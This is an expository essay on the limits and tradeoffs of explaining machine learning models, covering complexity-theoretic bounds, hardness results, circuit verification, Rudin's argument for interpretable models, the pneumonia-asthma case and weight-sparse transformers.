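The theorem guarantees at least one wrong answer but doesn't show how many there are. Suppose a lender has a billion possible applicants, all numbered. It approves everyone who earns more than €35,000 and refuses everyone else, except that it reverses the decision for 1,000 applicants picked at random. A complete description has to identify those 1,000, which takes more than 21,000 bits. The rule "approve above €35,000" is far shorter and is wrong about one applicant in a million.

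Rao then argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. That conclusion requires the error to be large, but the theorem proves only that there is some error. Rao writes that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap grows between a model's complexity and what a person can take in. In the lender's case, however, the gap can grow while the error shrinks. With a thousand times as many applicants, the 1,000 exceptions would take more than 31,000 bits to identify, yet the short rule would be wrong about only one applicant in a billion. Rao's bound concerns the worst case, where a single wrong yes-or-no answer already counts as the maximum error, and almost every useful summary fails that standard.

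The error is large when a model has no pattern to summarise. For random yes-or-no functions, Rao's calculation supports an error on at least a quarter of all inputs when the explanation is up to about 18 per cent as long as the full table of answers. Rao claims the same for explanations nearly as long as the table, but a program could list three quarters of the answers, output "no" for the rest, and be wrong about only one input in eight. But a trained model is useful because it has picked up patterns, so a random function is a poor guide to it.

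If a model's output changes gradually with its inputs, an account of the model can be much shorter if it allows some error. Rao's method divides the inputs into a grid and records one output for each cell. With 1,000 inputs and ten steps for each, the grid has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cells. If the data lie close to a surface of only ten dimensions, roughly 10¹⁰ cells are enough, but nobody could read an account with ten billion entries either.

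### An inequality that links explanation to performance

Suzuki and Wang bring in how well the model performs. In their set-up, a model that receives an input x gives each possible output y a probability, written Q(y|x). An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed interpreting program can compute all these probabilities from it, as precisely as anyone wants. Suzuki and Wang prove that

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

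With logarithms to base 2, every term is a number of bits:

- **−log Q(y|x)** is the model's surprise at y. If the model gave y a probability of 1/8, the surprise is 3 bits. A model that performs well has little surprise, on average, at the right outputs.
- **L|e|** is the size of the explanation. |e| is its length in characters, and L is the largest number of bits that any character needs, which is 7 for the basic English character set known as ASCII.
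- **2 log(L|e| + 1)** is a small extra cost for marking where the explanation ends.
- **C(y|x)** is the length of the shortest program that produces y when someone gives it x.
- **c** is a constant, in fact a negative one. It depends on the programming language and the interpreting program, but not on the model, the input or the output.

The proof uses the explanation to send a message from a sender who knows y to a receiver who knows only x.

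1. The sender transmits the explanation, with a marker to show where it ends.
2. The receiver runs the interpreting program on it and obtains the model's probability for every possible output.
3. Both of them arrange the possible outputs in the same order along a line from 0 to 1, and give each a stretch as long as its probability.
4. The sender transmits a number that picks out y's stretch. A stretch of 1/8 takes about 3 bits to pick out, and in general the number takes −log Q(y|x) bits plus a few more.

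Since the receiver now has y, the sender's full transmission and the fixed instructions for decoding it together form a program that produces y from x. The shortest such program cannot be longer than this one, which proves the inequality.

If we ignore the constant, an explanation of 10,000 ASCII characters (three or four pages) supplies 70,000 + 2 log 70,001, or about 70,032 bits. If the shortest program for the right output has a million bits, the model's surprise must make up the other 929,968, so the model gave the right output a probability of at most 1 in 2⁹²⁹⁹⁶⁸. A model that gave the right output any reasonable chance therefore could not have a complete four-page explanation.

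Suzuki and Wang conclude that a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together, although any three can. In a simple environment, such as one where the right output is always a copy of the input, one line can fully explain a perfect model. If poor performance is acceptable, engineers can replace the model with one simple enough to explain. If length doesn't matter, the model's weights can serve as a complete explanation. Methods such as LIME and SHAP keep the explanation short but give up complete faithfulness. Suzuki and Wang recommend this tradeoff for most applications and want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

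### Where the inequality applies

For many decisions, including a single loan, bail or medical decision, the inequality does not rule out a complete explanation. A program can always contain the output and print it, so C(y|x) cannot exceed the length of the output by more than a constant. A lender's "refuse" is one bit long. A chatbot's 500-word answer is about 20,000 bits, which is less than the four-page explanation supplies. The inequality therefore holds for these outputs regardless of the model.

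It becomes informative when many inputs are treated as one. Suppose the input x is a million applicants and the output y is the list of right decisions, one bit each. If the right decisions follow no pattern, C(y|x) is about a million bits. A model with a complete explanation of 10,000 characters would then have an average surprise of at least 0.93 bits per decision, hardly better than the 1 bit of a coin toss. If the right decisions instead follow a formula, such as the one that added points for income and subtracted them for missed payments, the shortest program stays short for any number of applicants, and a perfect model can have a perfect one-line explanation.

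Most real tasks are somewhere in between. Suppose a short rule gives the right decision for 95 per cent of the million applicants, and the other 5 per cent follow no pattern. The list of right decisions takes about 286,000 bits to describe. A model that follows the rule with 95 per cent confidence has a complete explanation of a line or two, which is consistent with the inequality. A model that was right and certain every time would need an explanation of about 41,000 characters. So under the inequality, only the last 5 per cent of accuracy requires a long explanation. In this example, the model could gain that accuracy only by memorising the exceptions, which would not help with the next million applicants.

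Some memorised knowledge does stay useful. A chatbot that can give the birth dates of a million people has stored about 15 bits for each, or 15 million bits in total, and a completely faithful explanation must contain every date. This is a real case of the conflict that Suzuki and Wang describe. But most people would be content to hear that the model has learned a million birth dates, without seeing the list, because understanding usually doesn't require complete faithfulness.

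A conflict arises only if a good model could have predicted the output and no short program produces it. Complicated outputs alone are not enough, because their complexity may be due to chance. Suppose a model must produce a million random coin tosses. A typical output has a complexity of about a million bits, but "each toss is heads with probability one half" is a short and completely faithful explanation of a perfect model. The surprise term accounts for all the complexity here. Suzuki and Wang prove that conflicts do occur, using a task where the right answer is always the same long string, which has no short description.

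The constant also matters more than it seems to, because it accounts for the size of the interpreting program. An explanation in English needs an interpreter that can process English and contains a lot of information about the world, so the interpreter might be enormous. The explanation can leave out any information the interpreter already contains. For example, "It plays the Sicilian Defence" is enough to describe a chess player's opening to a reader who knows chess. If the interpreter is as large as a language model, c could be tens of billions of bits below zero, and the inequality would allow very short explanations for almost anything.

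Nobody can settle the question for a particular model by measuring its complexity, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that for any consistent set of axioms, there is a length beyond which nobody can use them to prove that a specific object has no shorter description. Suzuki and Wang accept that there is little hope of computing their own measure in practice. They hypothesize that no short program will ever produce good text, and they point out that text generation worked poorly before large models.

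### A short description that nobody understands

A short description of a system may explain little about it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random weights, without any human games. Suppose engineers build a similar program and fix every source of chance, including the order of the arithmetic and the random seed. Anyone who runs the training code from that seed will get exactly the same weights, so the code and seed are a short description of those weights.

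The code and the seed might together take up 20,000 characters, or 140,000 bits, while the weights take up billions of bits. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, the code and seed are a completely faithful explanation of the finished player, because a computer can use them to work out every move the player would make. A person could read them in less than half an hour, but she would learn only how the system practised. To find out from the code why it gave up a bishop on move 23, she would have to carry out millions of practice games in her head.

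So a description must be short to be understood, but shortness is not enough, as Suzuki and Wang say. They also note that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and suggest taking it into account in future work. For a person, running time is most of the difficulty, because an account is useful to her only if she can get from the description to the answer in a few steps.

The example also shows that the number of weights does not measure a model's complexity. A short program may be enough to generate a network with a billion weights, and certainly is if every weight is zero. But a program that recreates a language model by training it must include the training text, which can run to trillions of words. A language model's weights may therefore contain a lot of information that no short program could regenerate, though the number of weights gives only an upper limit on how much.

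### Accounts that exist but are hard to find

Even when a short and faithful account of a decision exists, someone has to find it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) works out how hard this is for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. It compares decision diagrams (which include decision trees), weighted sums like the lender's formula, and neural networks with several layers.

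| Question | Decision diagram | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k features reverse this decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer features settle this decision, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of features settle it? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

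A problem is "easy" if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists assume, no method does this for every instance of an NP-complete problem. The same is true of coNP-complete problems, where one counterexample proves that the answer is "no" but nobody knows a quick way to confirm a "yes". Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for a machine that could solve NP problems instantly. They think #P-complete problems, the counting equivalents of NP-complete problems, are harder still.

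None of these questions is easier to answer for neural networks than for the other models, and most are harder. Barceló and colleagues also found questions that are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. But the table also counts against the view that simple models are transparent in every respect. It is hard to find the smallest set of features that settles a decision in a decision tree, or to count completions for a plain weighted sum.

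Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025) studied similar questions about circuits. One was whether a network contains a circuit, within a given size limit, that produces the same output as the whole network for one input. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem. They also described an easier goal, a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which produces the same output and has at least one part that it needs to do so. A search that repeatedly halves the possibilities can find such a circuit in a network of a million parts with about 20 tests. The guarantee is weak, though, since every other part of the circuit could be superfluous.

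### Ways around the hardness results

These results concern the hardest instances, and a typical one may be much easier. Suppose a refused applicant's file has 100 yes-or-no features. There are 161,700 ways to change exactly three of them, and a computer could try them all quickly. There are about 17 trillion ways to change ten. But it would be of little use to an applicant to learn that ten changes would have got her the loan, so the lender can search only for explanations that change a few features.

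Another way around the problem is to ask about the average case. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, look for sets of features that settle a decision with at least some chosen probability. They found that this is easier for a whole population than for one person. The lender from the SHAP example shows why. It refuses only applicants who have both a missed payment and another loan. Assume that all four combinations are equally common:

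| Features fixed at the applicant's own values | Chance of the same decision, for an applicant with only a missed payment | The same chance, averaged over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Missed payment | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Missed payment and other loan | 1 | 1 |

The lender approves this applicant. Three of the four possible combinations of features lead to approval, but once her missed payment is fixed, only one of the remaining two does. Fixing that feature makes the decision less certain, so a search that adds or drops one feature at a time can go wrong for a single applicant. Bassan and colleagues prove that the share of combinations giving the same decision, averaged over everyone, never falls when another feature is fixed. A simple search therefore works for the population. It starts with all the features and drops them one by one, keeping the average above a chosen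 level, until no more can be dropped. No smaller selection from the remaining features would keep the average above that level.

This works quickly for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network, if the average covers a fixed set of data. If the features are also independent, a similar search finds a set whose size is within a known factor of the smallest possible. For a neural network's decision about a single person, which is what the refused applicant wants explained, Bassan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the smallest size, unless P equals NP. The population result covers only the people in the data, and it shows which features matter but not how the model combines them.

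Researchers can now also prove that a circuit is faithful, at least in small networks. They usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, which doesn't show whether it is faithful on other inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. They then run a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about every input in a region, to check that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount in that region. They find the circuit by starting from the whole network and removing one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

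The experiments covered four image-recognition networks, including one that reads handwritten digits and one that recognises traffic signs. Circuits that had passed the usual sampling tests stayed faithful throughout the region around the test images in only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of cases, depending on the network. The proven circuits did so in every case and were only slightly larger, averaging 29.6 parts for traffic signs, against 28.9 for the ordinary circuits. The ordinary method took less than a second, while the proofs took between 3 and 50 minutes on average.

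A circuit may be larger than necessary even if no single part can be removed without breaking it. Two parts may cancel each other out, so that removing either one changes the output but removing both does not. To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues first look for groups of parts such that removing a whole group always breaks the circuit. Any faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each group, so they search for the smallest set of parts that meets this requirement. That search is NP-complete too, but they report that modern software often solves it efficiently. In some runs, the search confirmed that the circuit from the one-at-a-time method was already as small as possible.

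Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle the largest models. Each proof also covers only a small region around chosen images. Even after a circuit is proven, someone has to work out what its 30 parts do, and several interpretations may fit.

Findings about typical networks are little help with one that somebody has made hard to read on purpose. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of network can plant a behaviour that nobody can feasibly detect, even with access to all the weights.

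### Could people grasp a complete account?

Philosophers discussed this problem before deep networks became common. Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in 2009, called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. A simulation with a trillion steps is opaque to everyone in this sense, even if each step is simple, and so is a large neural network.

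Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person, and ordinary opacity relative to a time as well. A network may be opaque to a loan applicant today and less so to a laboratory with better tools in ten years. Walmsley calls knowledge of a system's inner workings functional transparency, and considers it in many cases much harder to achieve than openness about the system's purpose and who runs it. This claim is more cautious than the claim that full transparency is impossible, and the evidence supports it better.

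Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the abilities that make large language models valuable are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture. Cheng reasons that a full explanation of a model would be a set of rules that people can read, and that a computer following those rules would be an expert system, the kind of AI that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down what they said. Because expert systems have always been much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists.

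Expert systems contained the rules people managed to write down after interviewing specialists, so their history does not limit what a set of rules could contain. A computer running a language model also follows rules, each of which is a simple multiplication or addition that anyone can read. Cheng must therefore mean a set of rules small enough for a person to understand. The dispute is about whether such a set could match a language model, and the failure of earlier attempts is evidence that it could not, but does not prove it.

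Cheng's second argument concerns why experts cannot put their skill into words. In an old Chinese story, Cook Ding carves an ox perfectly. The best angle for his knife depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the last stroke and much else, all of which affect one another. Cheng argues that separate if-then rules can never capture quantities that depend on one another continuously. But mathematics can often describe such quantities briefly. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, describes in one line how all the planets continuously pull on one another. Predicting where the planets will be in a thousand years still takes a great deal of calculation, as does predicting a self-taught chess program's moves from its code. A language model is also not truly continuous, because its weights have a limited number of digits.

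Cheng also rejects the idea that other AI systems could help people understand a network they cannot read unaided. Cheng argues that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no sufficiently complex system can fully describe itself, and that if a larger system explains a smaller one, somebody then has to explain the larger one. The appeal to Gödel is weak. His theorem is about which statements of arithmetic a formal system can prove, and programmers have long written programs that print their own complete code.

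The regress is a better objection, but it assumes that people must understand the explainer before they can use its explanation. Often they can check the explanation instead, just as a mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. If an AI system tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan without her other debt, anyone with access to the lender's model can test this by running it once with that debt removed.

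Other explanations are harder to check. Suppose the AI system's explanation is instead that her missed payment guaranteed the result, whatever else was in her file. For a neural network, confirming this is the coNP-complete question in the table above. One counterexample would refute it, but failing to find one after a million attempts would not prove it. She would need a verifier that could handle a model of that size, or she would have to trust the system. The same difficulty affects tools that translate a network's activations into sentences.

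Tools also reduce the need to hold a whole account in one's head. No engineer knows every part of an airliner, but the manufacturer's staff understand it between them, with the help of drawings, records and tests. People could use a million-page account of a network in the same way if it had a reliable index and each page described the model accurately. An investigator could look up the pages relevant to an accident and check them against the weights. She would not understand the whole network, and it would remain opaque to her by Humphreys's definition, but she could find out why it acted as it did in that case.

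## Does a more transparent model have to be less accurate?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a model must lose accuracy to become easier to read, and reports never having met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, meaning a model nobody can read. Many engineers expect this trade-off. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, included a chart of it in a call for research proposals, with accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units.

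The expectation has some basis. A large enough neural network can imitate any short list of rules, so the best network fits the training data at least as well as the best list does. But a lender wants good predictions about new applicants, and a flexible model can fit coincidences in the old records, such as three defaulters who happened to share a birthday. Only a comparison on new cases can show how much accuracy a readable model loses.

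### Why a readable model may be among the best

Suppose a lender would accept any model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best available. Researchers call the models that qualify the Rashomon set. Rudin argues that when this set is large, it probably contains at least one model that people can read. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, argues that under weak assumptions a large set must contain a simple model. Roughly, this is because simple models are spread throughout the space of possible models, so any large enough region will include one.

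Many models tend to be about equally accurate when chance limits them all. A borrower may default because of an illness or redundancy that nothing in the file predicts. If such events keep even a perfect model to 80 per cent accuracy, a model that captures only the main patterns might reach 79 per cent, and so might thousands of others. Chance plays little part in recognising a cat in a photograph, since people can nearly always do it, but nobody has written a short list of rules about pixels that identifies cats reliably.

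Rudin's argument therefore has two conditions. The data should form a table whose columns mean something on their own, like the number of missed payments, unlike the brightness of a single pixel. The analysts also have to prepare the data carefully, study the first results, improve the columns and fit the model again. Rudin did this to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. Reading the results let the team correct mistakes in the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models it found used only a few meaningful features. Most benchmarks fix the data in advance, so they don't measure this advantage of readable models.

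Even if a readable model exists, somebody has to find it. CORELS, a program that Rudin describes, searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The analyst chooses λ, the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, a list that uses three rules and gets 33 per cent of cases wrong has a value of 0.36. A ten-rule list that gets 30 per cent wrong has a value of 0.40, so the program prefers the shorter one. Finding the best list is very hard in the worst case, but CORELS took less than a minute on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It produced this model of who will be arrested within two years:

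1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list's rates of each kind of error were similar to those of COMPAS, the secret risk score that uses more than 130 factors. That is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about complicated learned models. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning method, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the owner published it. The better evidence is Rudin's report that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predict reoffending about equally well, across many definitions of reoffending and types of crime.

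A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three entries. A complicated model can therefore be less accurate in everyday use than it was in tests.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that researchers can now find the Rashomon set, and concludes that there is "often no excuse" for still using black boxes. A bank could search the set for convenient explanations, as Bordt and colleagues warned, but a regulator could also use it to find a fairer model that is just as accurate.

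### Comparisons on tables of data

Many comparisons report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". For a model that predicts risk of death, the AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. For example, a model might give risks of 0.8 and 0.3 to two patients who died, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three who survived. It ranks five of the six pairs correctly, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order counts, so halving every risk would make accurate estimates wrong without changing the AUC.

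Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared readable and opaque models as part of a study of explanation methods. Eight of their 13 real datasets involved sorting cases into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. These eight had between 270 and 5,404 cases each. They split each dataset into training and test cases in 20 different ways. The readable models included an additive model, which gives points for each feature's value and adds them up. The lender's formula for income and missed payments was a simple example, but in this study the points could follow a curve instead of a straight line.

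| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 |
| Additive model with curves | 0.900 |
| Weighted sum of the features | 0.883 |
| Same answer for everyone | 0.500 |

Out of 1,000 pairs, the additive model would rank 17 fewer correctly than the black boxes. The gap could be larger in practice, because 0.917 is an average over four types of black box, and a company would use whichever type did best on its own data.

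Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions between features, such as the extra risk that the lender's model added when an applicant had both a missed payment and another loan. A purely additive model cannot represent these interactions. A model can include terms for a few pairs of features and stay readable, because people can view each pair as a coloured grid. The additive model in this comparison had no such terms, so a readable model that included them might close part of the gap.

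Kruschel and colleagues also compared interpretable models, mainly additive ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) calls the result strong evidence against the presumed trade-off, but notes that the comparison left out other kinds of interpretable model.

The simplest models sometimes do much worse. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) tested several models on seven datasets, four of which appear below. The scores are F1 scores averaged over the classes, and 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and XGBoost combines many decision trees.

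| Task | Logistic regression | One decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| High or low income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Type of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

A weighted sum loses very little accuracy on credit risk, but it is almost useless for gestures. The forest data suggest that meaningful columns are not enough for a weighted sum to match a flexible model, since their columns include elevation and slope. With 581,012 cases, a flexible model has enough examples to learn fine local detail, and forest type probably depends less on chance than loan repayment does. This comparison included no additive models with curves, so it may exaggerate how much accuracy the best readable model would lose.

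Some readable models are also more accurate than others. Billa and colleagues tested nine interpretable methods for predicting quantities on 137 datasets, and seven for sorting cases into two classes on another 79. For quantities, explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, performed best. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and plain weighted sums did worst. For sorting cases, explainable boosting machines were slightly better than the others and a method called naive Bayes did badly, but the rest performed too similarly to rank reliably. Measurable properties of a dataset, such as its size, did not help predict which method would perform best, so an analyst who needs a readable classifier will have to try several.

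Methods that can represent more complicated patterns took 10 to 100 times as long to train as the simple ones. A program that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as the standard method, which adds one branch at a time. The program's trees were much smaller and very slightly less accurate. The extra minutes hardly matter for a bank that trains a model a few times a year. Subject experts' time, which Rudin lists among the costs of readable models, is likely to be the larger expense.

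### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. Doctors could treat low-risk patients at home, which cost less and was safer, since hospitals expose people to other infections. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and a lead of about 0.02 on another. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients.

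The reason was that another, readable model had learned a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the rule to send asthmatic patients home, they would have missed the treatment that lowered their risk.

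Testing the model on more records of the same kind could not have exposed this problem. Suppose that 5 in 100 asthmatic patients die under the usual care, compared with 11 in 100 other patients (invented figures). A model that learns these rates from the training records will score well on the test records, because the rates there are the same. The test measures how well the model predicts who dies under existing care, but the hospital needs to know which patients would die if it sent them home. Correcting the model would slightly lower its test score, because its risk estimate for asthmatic patients would no longer match the records.

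The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received intensive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the false pattern about asthma too, but the researchers could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

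About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. They trained an additive model that also had terms for ten pairs of features on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
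| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |

The readable models did best, though only 0.014 separated the best model from the worst. Neural networks in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, so the additive model with pairs roughly matched them.

The model has one graph for each feature. A doctor finds the patient's value on each graph, reads off the points, and adds them to a starting score of about −2.2. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the total, s, into a probability of death, so the starting score alone gives 10 per cent. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 points, which raises the risk to about 14 per cent if the other features contribute zero points. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises the risk to about 30 per cent or more.

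The graph for asthma showed the old mistake immediately. Caruana and colleagues explain that an expert can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which the original project had missed. They suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and would check this before changing the model. The graph for heart rate showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Someone had entered every rate in that range as zero, meaning "normal".

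An engineer could have found the asthma problem in a neural network by switching the asthma entry on and off for many patients and watching the predicted risk. But the effect might differ from patient to patient, and the engineer would have to repeat the test for every feature and combination that might be wrong. In an additive model, a term that depends on one feature adds the same points for everyone with the same value, so a single graph shows its effect for all patients. Deleting the asthma term may not fully fix the problem, though, because the data also have a column for wheezing, which is common in asthma, and the wheezing term may still contain part of the same error.

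Caruana (2017) later made the general point in a talk, using the example of an imaginary hospital. The hospital's model has learned from a million patients and has an AUC of 0.95 on test data, but Caruana argues that it is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

### How much people need to be able to read

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to look through in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues applied the same method to predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. That dataset had 3,956 features, and the resulting model had 4,456 terms. It was almost as accurate as boosted trees (an AUC of 0.783 versus 0.784), but it had thousands of graphs, too many for anyone to study. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by how much each raised a particular patient's risk, and usually fewer than 100 mattered for that patient.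 This explains single predictions well but is less useful for finding another problem like the asthma one, which could be in a graph that nobody has looked at.

Billa and colleagues distinguish three things people may mean by an interpretable model. A person may be able to work through the whole model, as with a small decision tree. Each part may have a clear meaning, as in an additive model, even if there are too many parts to keep in mind. Or only the procedure may be clear, as when a program finds the most similar past cases and copies their outcome. Billa and colleagues found no objective way to compare these kinds of interpretability, so they compared models by number of parts only within the same family, for example by counting the branches of two trees. For the same reason, a chart like DARPA's cannot have proper units on its explainability axis.

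A recent system shows how much the definition can matter. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) modifies TabICL, a large network that can make predictions about a new table without further training. TabICL turns each case into a list of 512 numbers, and a final layer, which is hard to read, turns those into a prediction. The modified version, KernelICL, replaces that layer with a weighted average. For a loan applicant, it averages the outcomes of past borrowers, giving more weight to those whose 512 numbers are more similar to hers. The lender can list every past borrower who influenced the result and how much weight each one had.

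On 55 datasets of 645 to 109,099 cases each, KernelICL was right 82.88 per cent of the time and TabICL 83.05 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Averaging the predictions of many TabICL runs raised its accuracy to 83.33 per cent. KernelICL was not averaged in this way because a combination of runs would be harder to inspect.

However, the most accurate version spread its weight across many past cases. With a table of 10,000 past borrowers, it would be roughly like averaging 2,900 of them equally, which is too many for any applicant to check. When Miftachov and colleagues limited the system to the five most similar cases, accuracy fell to 81.28 per cent. Here, making the system list all its influences reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, while making the list short enough for a person to read reduced it by about 1.8.

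Even with the five cases, we don't know what the 512 numbers mean. The applicant may learn that four of the five borrowers most like her defaulted, but not why the network matched them to her. On a diabetes dataset, the five cases chosen for each patient tended to have similar blood sugar and body mass index, the main medical risk factors. This suggests that the matches made medical sense on that dataset, but the evidence comes from outside the model, as it does with post-hoc explanations.

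Elhadri and colleagues call their model, XNNTab, fully interpretable. It trains an ordinary neural network, uses a sparse autoencoder to split the network's activations into separate features, and makes its prediction from a weighted sum of these. Predictions on the forest data use an average of 115 features. The model's F1 score on that data was 0.878, better than the single decision tree but well below XGBoost. A separate program then describes the features with short rules, though some features get none. One feature in the income data is described as "not married, aged 37 or under, with less than a certain level of education", which fits only 61 per cent of the training cases that strongly activate it. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post hoc and not always complete. The weighted sum is faithful to the model, but someone who reads only the rules will sometimes be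 wrong about what the model does.

### Language and images

No short list of rules or set of graphs can translate a contract or write a computer program as well as a large language model can. If "transparent" means that a person can read the whole model, transparent models are far less capable at language tasks. Researchers have therefore tried to make networks easier to analyze part by part instead of replacing them.

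Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images, but argues that engineers can make such models interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy. For instance, a network might classify a picture by comparing it with earlier examples. A person can then check whether the examples resemble the new picture, although a network still determines what counts as similar, as in KernelICL. Cammarata's work on image models also suggests that part of the difficulty comes from poor design.

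One practical reason to want this is that tests can miss a model's reliance on misleading details. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine. Patients X-rayed with a portable machine may be too ill to walk to the radiology department, so the word can improve predictions in one hospital and worsen them in another with different equipment. As with asthma, a test on images from the same hospital would not reveal the problem.

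In language, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make circuits simpler from the start. They work at OpenAI, and their models use the transformer design, as most language models do. In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is in use, so a concept can spread over many neurons, as in superposition. Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections:

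1. Begin training an ordinary transformer to predict the next piece of text, in this case Python code.
2. After every update to the weights, keep the largest ones in each layer's tables and set all the others to zero.
3. Lower the number of weights to keep as training proceeds. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero at the end.

They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. In one, the model must close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as possible while keeping performance above a set standard, then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Removing just the circuit from the full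 network severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary for the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. The researchers took about a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen the tasks these circuits perform because they looked simple.

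The researchers also used a second circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. In a long list, the average becomes so small that they expected the model to lose track of the nesting, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on the same lists. Studying a readable model can therefore reveal weaknesses in unreadable ones.

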